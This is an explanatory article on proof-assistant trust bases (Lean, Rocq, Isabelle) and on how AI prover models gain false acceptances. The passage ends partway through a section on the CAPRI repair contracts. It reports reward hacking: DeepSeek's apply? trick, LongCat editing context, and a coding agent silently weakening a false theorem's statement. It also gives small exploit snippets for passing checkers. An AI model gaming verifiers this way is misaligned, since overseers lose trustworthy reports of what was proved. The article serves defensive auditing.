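# Escape hatches in Coq/Rocq and Isabelle compared with Lean: accepting or rejecting proofs written by AI

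## How Lean, Rocq and Isabelle decide that a theorem is proved

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs. Someone writes a mathematical statement and an argument for it in a precise language, and the program accepts the argument only if each step follows by fixed rules of logic. Lean, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Isabelle are among the most widely used proof assistants. In *50 years of proof assistants* (2025), Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who began Isabelle in the 1980s, traces the field from small exercises about programs to results such as Georges Gonthier's proof of the four colour theorem in Coq and the verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel, in Isabelle.

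AI models called prover models now write many of the proofs that proof assistants check. Nagashima (2026), in *ProofStudio*, cites a project in which Anthropic and a company named Theorem had the model Claude prove in Rocq that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries cannot crash, under stated assumptions about execution and input size. Such proofs are appealing because nobody has to read them, provided that the proof assistant's acceptance is enough to establish the theorem. How far that acceptance can be relied on depends on how the proof assistant processes the source text before accepting or rejecting the proof.

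### One small theorem in three languages

Take the statement that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. In Rocq it might look like this:

```
Theorem n_plus_zero : forall n : nat, n + 0 = n.
Proof.
  induction n as [| m IH].
  - reflexivity.
  - simpl. rewrite IH. reflexivity.
Qed.
```

Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025) work through the same theorem, a standard textbook exercise, in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification with Proof Assistants*. A natural number in Rocq is either 0 or S m, the successor of another natural number m. Addition is defined by cases on the left-hand number, so 0 + k computes to k, and S m + k computes to S (m + k). Therefore 0 + n = n holds by computation alone, while n + 0 = n needs further reasoning.

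Rocq first translates the opening line into its core language, a step called elaboration, which replaces notation such as + with the function it stands for. The lines after `Proof` are tactics, commands that transform the current goal. `induction` splits the goal into the base case 0 + 0 = 0 and the step S m + 0 = S m. For the step, the author may assume m + 0 = m, which is named IH. `reflexivity` closes the base case, since both sides compute to 0. In the step, `simpl` turns the left side into S (m + 0), and `rewrite IH` replaces m + 0 with m, which makes both sides identical. `Qed` then triggers the check that determines whether Rocq accepts the theorem as proved.

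The other two versions are shorter. Lean comes first, then Isabelle:

```
theorem n_plus_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
  rfl
```

```
lemma n_plus_zero: "n + 0 = (n::nat)"
  by (induct n) simp_all
```

Lean defines addition by recursion on the right-hand number, so n + 0 computes to n and `rfl` (reflexivity) is enough. Isabelle, like Rocq, needs induction, and `simp_all` runs its simplifier, which rewrites with known equations, on both cases. All three files pass without an error, but what that result rests on differs a great deal between Isabelle and the other two.

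### Lean and Rocq: build a term, then check its type

Lean and Rocq treat a proposition as a type and a proof of it as a term of that type, a term being an expression in the core language. The tactics in the Rocq script establish nothing by themselves. They assemble a proof term, a complete proof in the form of an object that a kernel can check again. Apart from details of display, this is the one for our theorem:

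```
fun n => nat_ind (fun k => k + 0 = k)
           eq_refl
           (fun m IH => eq_ind_r (fun k => S k = S m) eq_refl IH)
           n
```

Here `nat_ind` is the principle of induction. It takes a property, a proof that 0 has the property, a function that turns a proof for m into a proof for S m, and the number n. `eq_refl` proves that a thing equals itself, and `eq_ind_r` substitutes equals for equals.

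At `Qed`, Rocq sends this term to the kernel, the part of a proof assistant that applies the rules of the logic and must be correct for its results to be trusted. The kernel works out the type of each piece of the term and compares it with the type required in that position. The base case requires a proof of 0 + 0 = 0. `eq_refl` can only prove equations whose two sides compute to the same value, so the kernel computes 0 + 0, gets 0, and accepts. If the statement had been n + 1 = n, the kernel would have computed 0 + 1, got 1 instead of 0, and rejected the term, whatever tactics had produced it.

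The kernel is fairly small. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists the main parts of Lean's kernel as names, expressions, declarations, environments that map names to declarations, and universe levels (a ranking of types that blocks paradoxes of self-reference), plus functions for handling them. Tactics and elaboration are outside the kernel. According to the Rocq manual, users can install plugins with elaborate tactics without worrying about bugs in them, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Lean's manual gives the same assurance.

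That assurance concerns the trusted base, which is all the software that must be correct for an accepted proof to be a proof. Its main part is the kernel, but it also includes the compiler that built the kernel, the code that reads files, and the code that shows the user which statement was accepted. The display code matters because the kernel receives only the elaborated form of a statement, not "n + 0 = n" as a person typed it.

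Lean and Rocq also store finished proofs in compiled files, which have the extension `.olean` in Lean and `.vo` in Rocq. An auditor can later load a stored proof term and check it with a kernel again without running any tactics. This is a recheck, a second check of the finished result by a separate process or program. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains the principle behind rechecking, which is named after N. G. de Bruijn, whose AUTOMATH system dates from 1968. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs, so that a sceptic need only trust that program and the logic.

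### Isabelle: a type of theorems that only the kernel can fill

Isabelle takes a different approach, which descends from Robin Milner's work on the proof assistant LCF. Milner built the first version at Stanford in 1972, but its stored proofs kept filling the memory of a computer that could address little more than a megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, he designed the programming language ML and used its type system to make storing proofs unnecessary. The 1979 manual, quoted in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012), states that "all values of type thm must be theorems".

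In Isabelle, `thm` is an abstract data type. Code outside the kernel can pass around a `thm` and read its statement, but can create one only by calling kernel functions, each of which carries out one rule of the logic. One function takes a proposition A and returns the theorem "A, assuming A". Another takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns "B". No kernel function returns a `thm` stating n + 1 = n, and ML's type checker rejects code that tries to construct one directly. This design, in which theorems are values of a protected type and no proof object needs to exist, is called the LCF architecture.

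Isabelle proves n + 0 = n roughly as follows. It starts with the trivially true theorem "n + 0 = n implies n + 0 = n", whose premise serves as the goal. Applying induction combines this theorem with the induction rule to produce a new theorem, whose premises are the base case and the step case. The simplifier proves each premise through a series of kernel calls, each of which returns a new `thm`. When no premises remain, the last `thm` is n + 0 = n, and Isabelle stores it under the lemma's name. The intermediate theorems are not kept in memory. Mike Gordon, one of Milner's collaborators, compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who wipes off early steps to make room for later ones.

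A bad tactic can waste the user's time here, as in Lean, but it doesn't compromise the logic. In Milner's original scheme, a tactic returned the subgoals and a function meant to rebuild the theorem from their proofs. If that function was wrong, it either failed or produced some other true theorem.

An auditor of Isabelle work has the source text and a `thm` in the running system or a saved image. The `thm` normally records nothing about its derivation except which oracles it depends on. Oracles are registered functions that create theorems without kernel inferences, for instance from the output of a model checker. Paulson presented them in a 2012 talk as a break with LCF. Isabelle can also record proof terms on request, though Paulson said in the same talk that it does without them "most of the time". Rechecking an Isabelle result therefore normally means rerunning the source.

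### Are proof objects worth keeping?

Paulson has argued for years that proof objects are not needed. In *Why don't you use dependent types?*, Paulson (2025) calls them "completely unnecessary and a huge waste of space", because ML's type checker has already ensured that only legitimate steps ran and a transcript adds nothing to correctness. In the post *Why not just use Lean?* (2026), he adds that Lean and Rocq both have a sort of propositions in which all proofs of a given proposition evaluate to the same value. He therefore sees no reason to keep tens of megabytes of proof term whose content makes no difference. He would rather use the memory to run several automatic provers at once. To convince a sceptical mathematician, he would rather offer a proof text that a person can read, since an independent checker is another large program to trust.

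Saving memory is a weaker reason to discard proof terms than it was in the 1970s. Once Lean's kernel has accepted a theorem, later proofs normally use only its statement, so the term can be stored on disk. The argument that all proofs of a proposition are equal fits Lean better than Rocq. Rocq builds this equality into a separate sort, SProp, and users who want it for ordinary propositions add it as an axiom. In either system, an auditor may still want the term because it may be the only evidence that somebody else can examine, even if the logic gives it no significance beyond the theorem's truth.

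Paulson concedes in the 2022 post that a sceptic has to trust Isabelle's kernel, because Isabelle produces no certificate that can be checked independently. Lean does produce one, and its developers have built a good deal on it. De Moura, Lean's original author, describes in his talk *Lean* a public site that hosts independent kernels, including the C++ reference kernel, nanoda in Rust and lean4lean in Lean itself. Anyone can submit another kernel, and if two disagree, at least one has a bug.

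In July 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a Lean "refutation" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. The proof exploited a gap in Lean's kernel. According to Lean's release notes of July 2026, nanoda did not share that gap, so an independent check should have caught the false proof, but Kumar had found an unrelated bug in nanoda and used both in the same proof. Paulson notes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle has had soundness bugs as well. Lean's design still has a real drawback here, because the gap was in the kernel's handling of data types. Lean's and Rocq's kernels evaluate recursive functions and check the definitions of new data types themselves, which helps keep proof terms to a manageable size, while Isabelle does that work outside its kernel and derives the results as theorems.

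For proofs by human colleagues, I think either design is adequate, and the choice depends on taste and libraries. Machine-written proofs favor the design that stores a proof term. In 2022 Paulson imagined a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it, perhaps by tampering with how the proof assistant reads and displays formulas. He said that planning for this "smacks of paranoia". A suspicious client can take a stored term out of the process where the contractor's code ran and check it in a clean one. Isabelle theorems have no such portable form by default, so rechecking one means rerunning its source, including any code the source contains.

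### When the verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, a program scores them, and an update makes the kind of attempt that scored well more likely. A proof assistant is an attractive scorer because it needs no human judge. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, write the basic scoring rule as a function g of the proof Y, with g(Y) = 1 if Y passes Lean's verifier and g(Y) = 0 otherwise. Training then compares each attempt's score with the average score of a group of attempts at the same problem.

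Programs outside the kernel compute the model's reward. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), for example, uses the Kimina Lean Server, which receives proof text over the network and has Lean compile it. The server returns a success status and any error messages, and indicates whether the text used `sorry`, Lean's command for skipping a proof. Another program converts that reply into a reward. Training therefore favours any file that receives a reward of 1, including files that are not real proofs.

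Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard theorem. Seven are legitimate but fail. The eighth contains an odd construction that the checking chain mishandles, and it scores 1. Because it is the only attempt above the group's average, the training update reinforces whatever the model did there, making the trick more likely on the next problem. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone or representing the trick as a trick. Search plus selection has the same effect as an opponent probing for weaknesses, so the defences must be strong enough to stop an opponent.

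Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, expect such models to exploit "any verification loophole that increases reward", and DeepSeek's developers reported a case in one of their prover models in 2025. Lean's guide to validating proofs defines an "honest" proof as one that may contain mistakes and buggy tactics, and a "malicious" proof as one that goes out of its way to mislead. It classifies AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious.

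Specialists disagree about how often a false proof would escape notice. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two authors who sign as Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof with a hidden flaw will pass Lean's strictest checking tool and then survive at least 48 hours of expert discussion. Both expect models to cheat. Max, who works in security and formal methods, doubts that reviewers will catch code written to get past them. Thomas, who writes Lean extensions for a living, thinks a hack that fools one inspection tends to fail another. Kumar's malformed data type, for instance, causes an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary source code. Thomas may well be right about a celebrated result that experts are examining closely, but during training a model is rewarded before any expert has looked at its proof.

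### Six ways to a false acceptance

A false acceptance is a verdict of "proved" on a submission that does not prove the assigned statement. Suppose the task is to prove that n + 1 = n for every n, which is false. A submission can still be accepted by six kinds of route.

1. Changed statement. The file proves n + 0 = n under the name that the task prescribes, or redefines + a few lines earlier, so that the prescribed line looks the same and means something else. The kernel makes no error, since the proof is a good proof of what the file actually states.

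2. Missing proof or added axiom. The author writes a placeholder, a command that stands in for a missing proof (`Admitted` in Rocq, `sorry` in Isabelle and Lean), or declares n + 1 = n as an axiom, a statement assumed without proof, and then cites it. Nagashima's ProofStudio, which runs these systems in a browser, accepts documents with placeholders when the user presses "Check". In Lean's editor the marks that signal a proved theorem appear even if a lemma it depends on contains `sorry`.

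3. Disabled check. Some definitions would wreck the logic if the system let them through. Let f be a function whose result is a proof of a contradiction and whose whole definition is "call f again". It never returns anything, but its type says that a contradiction has a proof, and from a contradiction n + 1 = n follows, like everything else. Rocq rejects f by default and has a setting that turns the relevant check off.

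4. Trusted outside computation. The proof assistant runs a program and takes its answer as a theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the danger with a short Lean file that relies on `native_decide`, a tactic that evaluates a test with compiled code. The theorem is true, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but the file does not prove it. Use of the tactic puts Lean's compiler into the trusted base.

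5. Code that alters the check. All three systems let a file extend the proof assistant itself, in Lean's own language, in OCaml plugins for Rocq or in ML for Isabelle. As Thomas explains, a Lean file can replace the code behind the word `theorem`, or even the parser, and a reader of the source would then have no idea what the system had processed.

6. Soundness bug. A programming error lets the proof assistant accept a proof of a false statement, as Lean's kernel did with Kumar's file.

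Lean's release notes separate kernel bugs that only a hostile program in the same process can exploit from bugs that survive when someone exports the proof and checks it elsewhere. Exploiting the first kind takes code in the file as well as a kernel error, and checking the proof in a clean process removes the danger. Only using a different kernel or fixing the bug helps against the second kind.

The definition excludes mistakes by whoever set the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five Lean benchmarks and their variants and found 398 defects that a machine could certify, including theorems whose hypotheses contradict each other. A proof of such a theorem may be worthless, but no check on the proof will reveal this, because the model has proved exactly what the task set.

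An escape hatch, strictly speaking, is a documented feature that lets a proof assistant accept a statement without fully checking its proof. Examples include placeholders, axioms, switches that disable checks, and facilities for trusting outside computation. Each has honest uses. For example, `Admitted` lets an author sketch a long development and fill the gaps in any order. Because the designers meant people to use these features, they mostly leave marks that appear in an assumption audit, a query that lists what a theorem rests on. In the Fermat example, the audit lists an extra axiom with `native_decide` in its name. A redefined `+` or a kernel bug leaves no such mark.

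The routes also differ in how easily a model can find them. `sorry` is a single word that appears throughout the public Lean code that models learn from, whereas Kumar's exploit required specialist knowledge of two kernels. A model in training will presumably find the easiest routes first, and after developers close one, the model still gets the same reward for finding the next.

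## How AI provers have obtained false acceptances

The best-documented false acceptances obtained by a prover model involve `apply?`, an everyday Lean command that searches the library for a lemma that fits the current goal. The model's developers counted the proofs as successes even though Lean's kernel never received them, so the false acceptances did not come from a kernel error.

### The theorems that Lean dropped

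Jiang (2025) reported on 30 April, in the Lean community's public chat thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, that a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had set a record on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. DeepSeek reported that the model had solved 49 problems. The company had trained it by reinforcement learning against Lean, and it came in a large version and a small one with 7 billion parameters. The next day Wang Jingting, who had been trying the small version, noticed that both sample proofs in an appendix to DeepSeek's report used `apply?` and seemed to establish nothing else of substance.

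One of the two is about an n-by-n matrix with entries 1 or −1 and mutually orthogonal rows. The task is to show that if the matrix contains an a-by-b block of ones, then ab ≤ n. The model's proof never used the orthogonality, but the claim is false without it, since a matrix of all ones is a counterexample. Jason Rute, a researcher on AI provers, noticed that the proof didn't use most of the assumptions and suspected a fault in either the benchmark or DeepSeek's checker.

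Reduced to a few lines, the trick looks like this:

```
theorem all_equal (a b : Nat) : a = b := by
  calc
    a = Cardinal.toNat a := by simp
    _ = Cardinal.toNat b := by apply?
    _ = b := by simp
```

The theorem states that any two natural numbers are equal, and its proof uses `calc` to chain equations. `Cardinal.toNat` turns a cardinal, the size of a possibly infinite set, into a natural number. The first and last steps only convert a and b to cardinals and back. The middle step is the false claim itself, and `apply?` can find no lemma for it.

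When `apply?` fails to close a goal, it leaves a hidden `sorry` there, so that people can carry on without an error about a goal they are still working on. Lean normally follows up with a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`. In Lean 4.9, the version DeepSeek used, no warning came. Thomas Zhu, a participant in the thread, and later Ammanamanchi and colleagues explained why:

1. The hidden `sorry` was of a kind called synthetic. Lean uses synthetic `sorry`s to keep going after it has reported an error, and it then holds back further messages, which would mostly be consequences of the first. `apply?` inserted one without having reported anything.
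2. `Cardinal.toNat` left a universe level open, and Lean could not fit that level into the theorem's statement. This is an error, but Lean held back the message.
3. Because of the error, Lean stopped before the step that sends a finished theorem to the kernel. The warning about `sorry` belongs to that step, so it never appeared.

Lean finished without an error or warning, but the theorem did not exist afterward. Trying to cite it in a later proof would have revealed this. DeepSeek's grader apparently did not check whether the theorem existed. Huajian Xin said in the thread that the checker for the previous model relied on Lean's warning messages, and that the new one should work the same way. If so, the grader accepted the proof because Lean had printed no messages.

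### How people found the fault

The participants took about two days to work this out, and several of their early theories were wrong. Auguste Poiroux ran all of DeepSeek's released solutions to miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 olympiad-style problems, through a checker under Lean 4.9 and at first found nothing wrong. Pietro Monticone then pointed to one that contained `apply?`. It was supposed to prove that n non-negative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least n. Some participants blamed the program that relays Lean's messages. Others blamed the code editor, which shows at most 500 messages, because `apply?` can print hundreds of suggestions.

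Zhu also ran into a separate fault in Lean 4.19. After a certain error, `#print axioms` reported that an unproved theorem depended on no axioms. Rute at first thought the model had exploited this fault too, but later withdrew the suggestion. DeepSeek used a much older Lean, and the 4.19 fault produces an error message that would stop an ordinary build.

Zhu tested the false proofs by hand against the usual checks under Lean 4.9. The editor, the project build and the message relay raised no error. Neither did lean4checker, a tool that runs stored proofs through the kernel again, presumably because the compiled file contained no such theorem. When asked for the theorem by name, Lean reported that the name was unknown. Two tools that compare a submission with a reference file also detected that the required theorem was missing.

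One of DeepSeek's 439 released miniF2F solutions was false, which lowers the validation result from 222 to 221 out of 244. The effect on the PutnamBench score was harder to judge, because both published examples were false and DeepSeek had not released the other proofs at the time of the discussion. Rute still expected the true number to be close to 49, since DeepSeek's report linked the `Cardinal` functions only to the small model.

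Lean's developers fixed the fault in version 4.20, though in users' tests theorems disappeared silently only in versions up to 4.12. The fix protects only those who upgrade, and upgrading can lower a prover's score. When a participant named Rex Wang tried DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions under Lean 4.19, 73 of them failed, mostly because the library had renamed theorems. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* cites a similar measurement for another prover model, Goedel-Prover-V2, which solved 90% of miniF2F with the older library and 80% with the newer one. Developers who want a high score therefore have a reason to keep grading with an old version that has known faults.

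### Did training teach the trick?

Evidence about cheating comes from models trained against a checker, models simply prompted for a proof, and agents told to find bugs. Only the models trained against a checker can show what training selects for.

DeepSeek's model belongs to this group, though the evidence that it learned the trick in training is circumstantial. Xin had not seen `apply?` in the previous model's proofs. The small model used infinite cardinals in problems about finite matrices and polynomials, where a mathematician would have no use for them. DeepSeek's report had presented this habit as a skill that the small model had discovered and the large one lacked. Zhu first thought the combination of `apply?` and cardinals was a coincidence, but changed position after finding that the cardinals made the errors disappear.

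Rute reasonably objected that a trick that can "prove" anything should appear throughout the 439 miniF2F solutions, yet it appears in only one. Leni Aniva, who works on software that connects models to Lean, replied that training had probably not gone on long enough for the trick to replace other behaviour. That is plausible, but confirming it would require DeepSeek's training records.

A later case, described in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), comes closer to an experiment. The grader checked that Lean accepted the file and that the target theorem still matched the assigned one, but it let the model edit the surrounding definitions and other context. The model learned several ways to cheat by changing that context. The developers then wrote a parser that inspects the structure of each submission, repaired the reward, and restarted training from step 80. They compared the cheating model at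 step 100 with the repaired one at step 96 on 1,024 training problems. The cheating model was good at producing fake proofs that passed the old checks, while the repaired one produced a higher share of valid proofs. Since both runs continued from about the same point and differed mainly in the reward, the gap in the grader very likely caused the cheating.

Sometimes the problem file already contains what a prover needs to obtain a false acceptance. The benchmark audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues covered about 10,000 problems, many of them duplicates, and produced 4,833 warnings. It sorts the faults into bad translations of the original problem, loopholes in the evaluation, and faults that arise as Lean and its library change. Of the 398 certified defects, 199 were unsound axioms, all of them in DeepSeek's benchmark ProverBench. A prover can cite such an axiom without adding anything to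 the file. The standard way of posing a problem carries the same risk, because later code can cite a theorem stated with `sorry` in place of its proof. The review recommends the Lean keyword `proof_wanted`, which records a statement without letting later code use it.

### False proofs under search

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, from August 2026, measured how often DeepSeek's small model still produced false acceptances more than a year later. The paper used existing prover models without further training and combined them with a tree search, a program that makes more attempts at approaches that have scored well so far.

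The search runs for four rounds on each problem. In each round it picks a promising partial plan, and a language model proposes four possible next steps in plain English. A critic, also a language model, scores each step between 0 and 1. The prover model then writes either two or eight complete Lean proofs for each step, and the share that compiles is added to the critic's score. The search passes the total back up the tree and uses it to guide the next round. This makes 32 or 128 attempts per problem, depending on the number of proofs per step. For comparison, the same models also made 32 or 128 independent attempts.

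The authors added `#print axioms` to every proof that the Kimina Lean Server had accepted as free of `sorry`, compiled it again, and struck out any theorem that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom Lean records when a proof has a gap. These are the results for DeepSeek's small model on the 659 PutnamBench problems:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Passed the grader | Left after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
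| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model appeared to beat Goedel-Prover-V2 by 44 problems to 36, but after the audit it trailed by 25 to 36.

Search produced more false proofs than independent attempts did, but also more real ones. At 128 attempts, 43% of the proofs from search were false, compared with 44% from independent attempts. At 32 attempts the shares were 41% and 31%, but those figures rest on eleven and four false proofs from a single run. The paper is right not to blame search for the cheating, because search seems to have multiplied what the model already did.

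The same audit found no dependence on `sorryAx` in any successful proof by Goedel-Prover-V2 or a third model, Kimina-Prover, on four benchmarks. Both models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so training against Lean does not always produce this cheat. Their graders may have caught it during training, which would explain the difference, but the audit did not test this. DeepSeek's model also had no false proofs accepted on miniF2F or two physics benchmarks.

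The study's explanation does not quite fit its own evidence. It attributes the false acceptances to the fault known from Lean 4.9, but the experiments ran on Lean 4.15. The false theorems were present there with `sorryAx` on their axiom lists, whereas in Lean 4.9 the theorems would have been missing. The study's printed example contains `apply?` but no cardinals. The problem may therefore have been in how the grading server handled Lean's reply, although an earlier run of the same server software had flagged one of DeepSeek's published proofs as incomplete.

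The paper calls for "kernel-level" auditing of proofs found by search. Its numbers support auditing, but "kernel-level" overstates the check, because `#print axioms` reads a record of what a theorem depends on and does not run the kernel again. In the 2025 thread, Patrick Massot, an experienced Lean user, called it a convenience command. The paper also acknowledges that its authors are not Lean experts and that their first screening looked only for known patterns. Running the command on every accepted proof partly made up for this, since it finds a hidden `sorry` regardless of how it got there.

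### Models that were only asked for a proof

A prover model's own description can make a failed attempt look worse than it was. Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to prove that the automorphism group of a certain eight-element group is isomorphic to the group itself. The problem came from *FATE*, their set of Lean problems in abstract algebra. After some reasoning, the model gave a one-line answer that was little more than `sorry`, which it described as "admittedly cheating" but sufficient for the Lean task.

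Jiang and colleagues class this as conscious cheating. It was not a false acceptance, because their checker rejects any proof containing `sorry`. It is also weak evidence about training, because a bare `sorry` triggers the warning that DeepSeek's grader seems to have looked for and so should have earned no reward. The remark shows that the model could describe the shortcut accurately and still submit it. A grader can't rely on a model to include such a remark, and the `apply?` proofs passed without one.

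Ordinary failures were much more common. Jiang and colleagues examined proofs whose informal mathematics was right but whose Lean code was wrong. Of 71 such proofs by DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, 63 changed the file's header, which holds the imports and settings, even though the instructions forbade it. Of 39 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 19 had faults such as a leftover `sorry`, endless repetition or unmatched brackets. Most of these failures look like incompetence, but a grader that compiles the file as returned would be checking the proof under imports and settings the model had chosen, whether or not the model gained anything by changing them.

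A deliberate attempt to break a proof assistant, such as Kumar's Collatz "refutation", shows that a fault exists and how much skill it takes to trigger, but not that a model rewarded for ordinary proofs would trigger it.

None of the trained models described here needed a kernel bug to obtain a false acceptance, so a grader should expect crude cheats first: proof gaps that its message filter misses, edits to the text around the theorem, and use of any available axiom.

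### No published case in Rocq or Isabelle

All of these cases come from Lean. No published work describes a prover model that learned to obtain false acceptances while training against Rocq or Isabelle. The closest report is an aside by Rute in the 2025 thread about Graph2Tac, a prover for Rocq. Rute and colleagues had come across an axiom of False (an assumed contradiction), which they had not thought to check for. Rute gives no further detail and does not suggest that training had favoured the axiom.

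The simplest explanation for there being fewer known exploits in Rocq and Isabelle is that fewer models train against them, so fewer can learn to exploit them. DeepSeek, LongCat, and Kim and Yun all used Lean. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes another Lean set-up, with 32 candidate proofs per theorem. Work on Rocq more often resembles *Adaptive Proof Refinement with LLM-Guided Strategy Selection* (2025), in which a language model helps to choose how to repair a failed proof.

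Narrower interfaces may also play a part. The Isabelle prover in *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026) proposes proof commands one at a time. Isabelle tries each command, and a search program decides where to go next. A model that can only propose the next command can't rewrite the theorem or add an axiom above it, although it could still propose `sorry` unless the program filters that out. This protection comes from the interface and has little to do with Isabelle. Aniva's Pantograph offers the same kind of step-by-step access to Lean and rejects any step that introduces a `sorry`. When Claude writes whole Rocq files, as in the library project that Nagashima cites, it isn't confined to proposing the next command.

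There may also be cases in Rocq or Isabelle that nobody has looked for. Outsiders found DeepSeek's false proofs because the company printed two of them and released hundreds of other solutions, and because a large community had the time and tools to check them. Even so, the first check of the miniF2F solutions missed the false one. If a Rocq or Isabelle team published only a success rate, outsiders would have no proofs to check.

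The lack of published cases in Rocq and Isabelle is probably due mostly to the small number of models trained on them, but some cases may have gone undetected. The published record gives no reason to think that either system is safer than Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that their classification of faults, which includes loopholes, applies to other proof assistants, although their software does not. A direct test would be to train a model against a simple Rocq or Isabelle grader and then audit every proof the grader accepts.

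## Fixing the statement and limiting what the model may edit

Checking a machine-written proof should begin with the statement, because no later test matters if the model has proved a different theorem. Paraskevopoulou (2026) describes such a case in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*. Over about 96 hours, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote some 7,800 lines of Rocq to prove that one stage of the CertiCoq compiler preserves the behaviour of the programs it translates. Part of the work concerned programs that never finish. The proof gave each program fuel, a number that limits how many steps it may take. The intended claim was that if a source program exhausts its fuel, the translated program exhausts at least as much, but this is false because translated programs sometimes need fewer steps. Instead of reporting the problem, the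 agent removed the fuel requirement from the statement and set the fuel to zero, which any program exhausts at once. Rocq accepted the result, and the change was noticed only during work on the top-level theorem.

The agent could do this because it was free to edit the whole repository. Narrower interfaces prevent this, but each still leaves some escape hatches open.

### What each interface leaves open

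The narrowest interface accepts one tactic at a time, as the Isabelle prover in *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* does. Its search program discards any proposed line that does not begin with an approved word such as `apply` or `by`. Such a filter has to check the whole line, because Isabelle allows several commands on one line and `apply simp sorry` would pass a check of the first word alone. Some legitimate-looking steps also need attention, such as `by eval`, which trusts the result of compiled code, and the `tactic` method, which runs embedded ML.

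*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) describes similar limits for Rocq. In each session, the agent can work on only one theorem in one source file. It can read files, look up lemmas and inspect the proof state after any earlier tactic, but only one of its four tools can change anything. That tool adds tactics to the end of the script, or keeps the first n lines and replaces the rest. Rocq rechecks the script after every edit. The set-up prevents the agent from changing the theorem statement or using `admit`, which gives up on a goal, or `shelve`, which hides one. `Qed` fails if such goals remain unproved, but a program that only counts visible goals could treat the proof as finished.

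ProofCoder can accept either a single tactic or a whole proof per edit. Afonso and colleagues found similar success rates for both on 280 program-verification tasks, so limiting a model to single tactics need not greatly reduce the number of tasks it solves. The limit does not stop the model from using an axiom or a contradictory hypothesis already in the file, since a single tactic can use either.

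A proof-body interface lets the model write everything between the statement and the end of the proof. Jones and Knottenbelt (2026), in *IsabeLLM*, use this approach in Isabelle: their tool inserts the model's raw text into the theory file (Isabelle's term for a source file) and stops when the file builds. Keeping the surrounding text fixed does not by itself fix the theorem. In this Rocq file, the task's author wrote the first two lines and the last, and the model wrote the three in between:

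```
Theorem n_plus_one : forall n : nat, n + 1 = n.
Proof.
  Abort.
  Theorem n_plus_one : True.
  exact I.
Qed.
```

The model can write `Abort` to drop the false theorem, then start a trivial one under the same name, which the author's own `Qed` completes. The file compiles, and nothing outside the region the model may edit has changed. In Isabelle, `oops` followed by a new lemma has the same effect.

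Rocq accepts `Axiom`, `Notation` and commands that change settings inside an unfinished proof, whereas Isabelle rejects theory-level commands such as `axiomatization` there. A model working in Isabelle has to leave the proof before it can use those commands, so it is especially important to block `sorry` and `oops`, which let it leave without finishing the proof.

Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) give a systematic rule for Rocq in *ProsaBuddy*, which describes an agent of the same name that proves lemmas about real-time scheduling. Rocq sorts its commands into classes by what they do, and ProsaBuddy's audit permits only two classes in a proof body: steps that advance the proof, and queries such as `Search` and `Print`. It rejects commands that start or end a proof, rewind the session or change the environment. Outside the proof body, the audit compares the file's syntax tree with that of a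 stored copy and allows only new imports from two trusted libraries. The audit runs in a separate process, so changes the agent made to its own Rocq session don't affect it.

A model that can edit a whole file or repository can use every escape hatch, including some far from the proof. It can weaken a definition, delete a neighbouring theorem or edit the build options. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge, 2026) requires everything up to and including the statement to stay unchanged. Its checker rejects axioms, placeholders and added imports, then recompiles the file alone in a clean directory. Because `lia` and `nra`, two tactics for routine arithmetic, need an import, the checker could reject valid proofs that used them. Once the system loaded these tactics in advance, agents gained 99 successes and lost five over two runs of 244 competition problems.

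### CAPRI: separate tests for the build and the edit

Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, measured how often a model goes beyond its assigned edit. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol twelve broken Isabelle proofs to repair, from four projects that they maintain themselves. Six were failures from the projects' own history, and six were working proofs whose bodies the researchers had removed. Each task had a contract, a file that marks the region open to editing, names the target theorem and lists forbidden commands. A repair has to pass two tests:

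```
Accept(R, R', C)   = Build(R') and Conforms(R, R', C)

Conforms(R, R', C) = protected(R) = protected(R')
                     and target(C) ∈ declarations(R')
                     and commands(R') ∩ forbidden(C) = ∅
```

Here R is the original repository, R' is the model's version and C is the contract. `Build` holds if Isabelle accepts R'. `protected` is all the text outside the editable region. This text must match byte for byte between R and R', so even a changed space is a violation.

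One patch shows why the build is not enough. The task was to prove a theorem about renaming, and the model instead added the theorem's conclusion as an assumption. In miniature, the trick looks like this:

```
lemma n_plus_one:
  assumes "n + 1 = (n::nat)"
  shows "n + 1 = n"
  by (rule assms)
```

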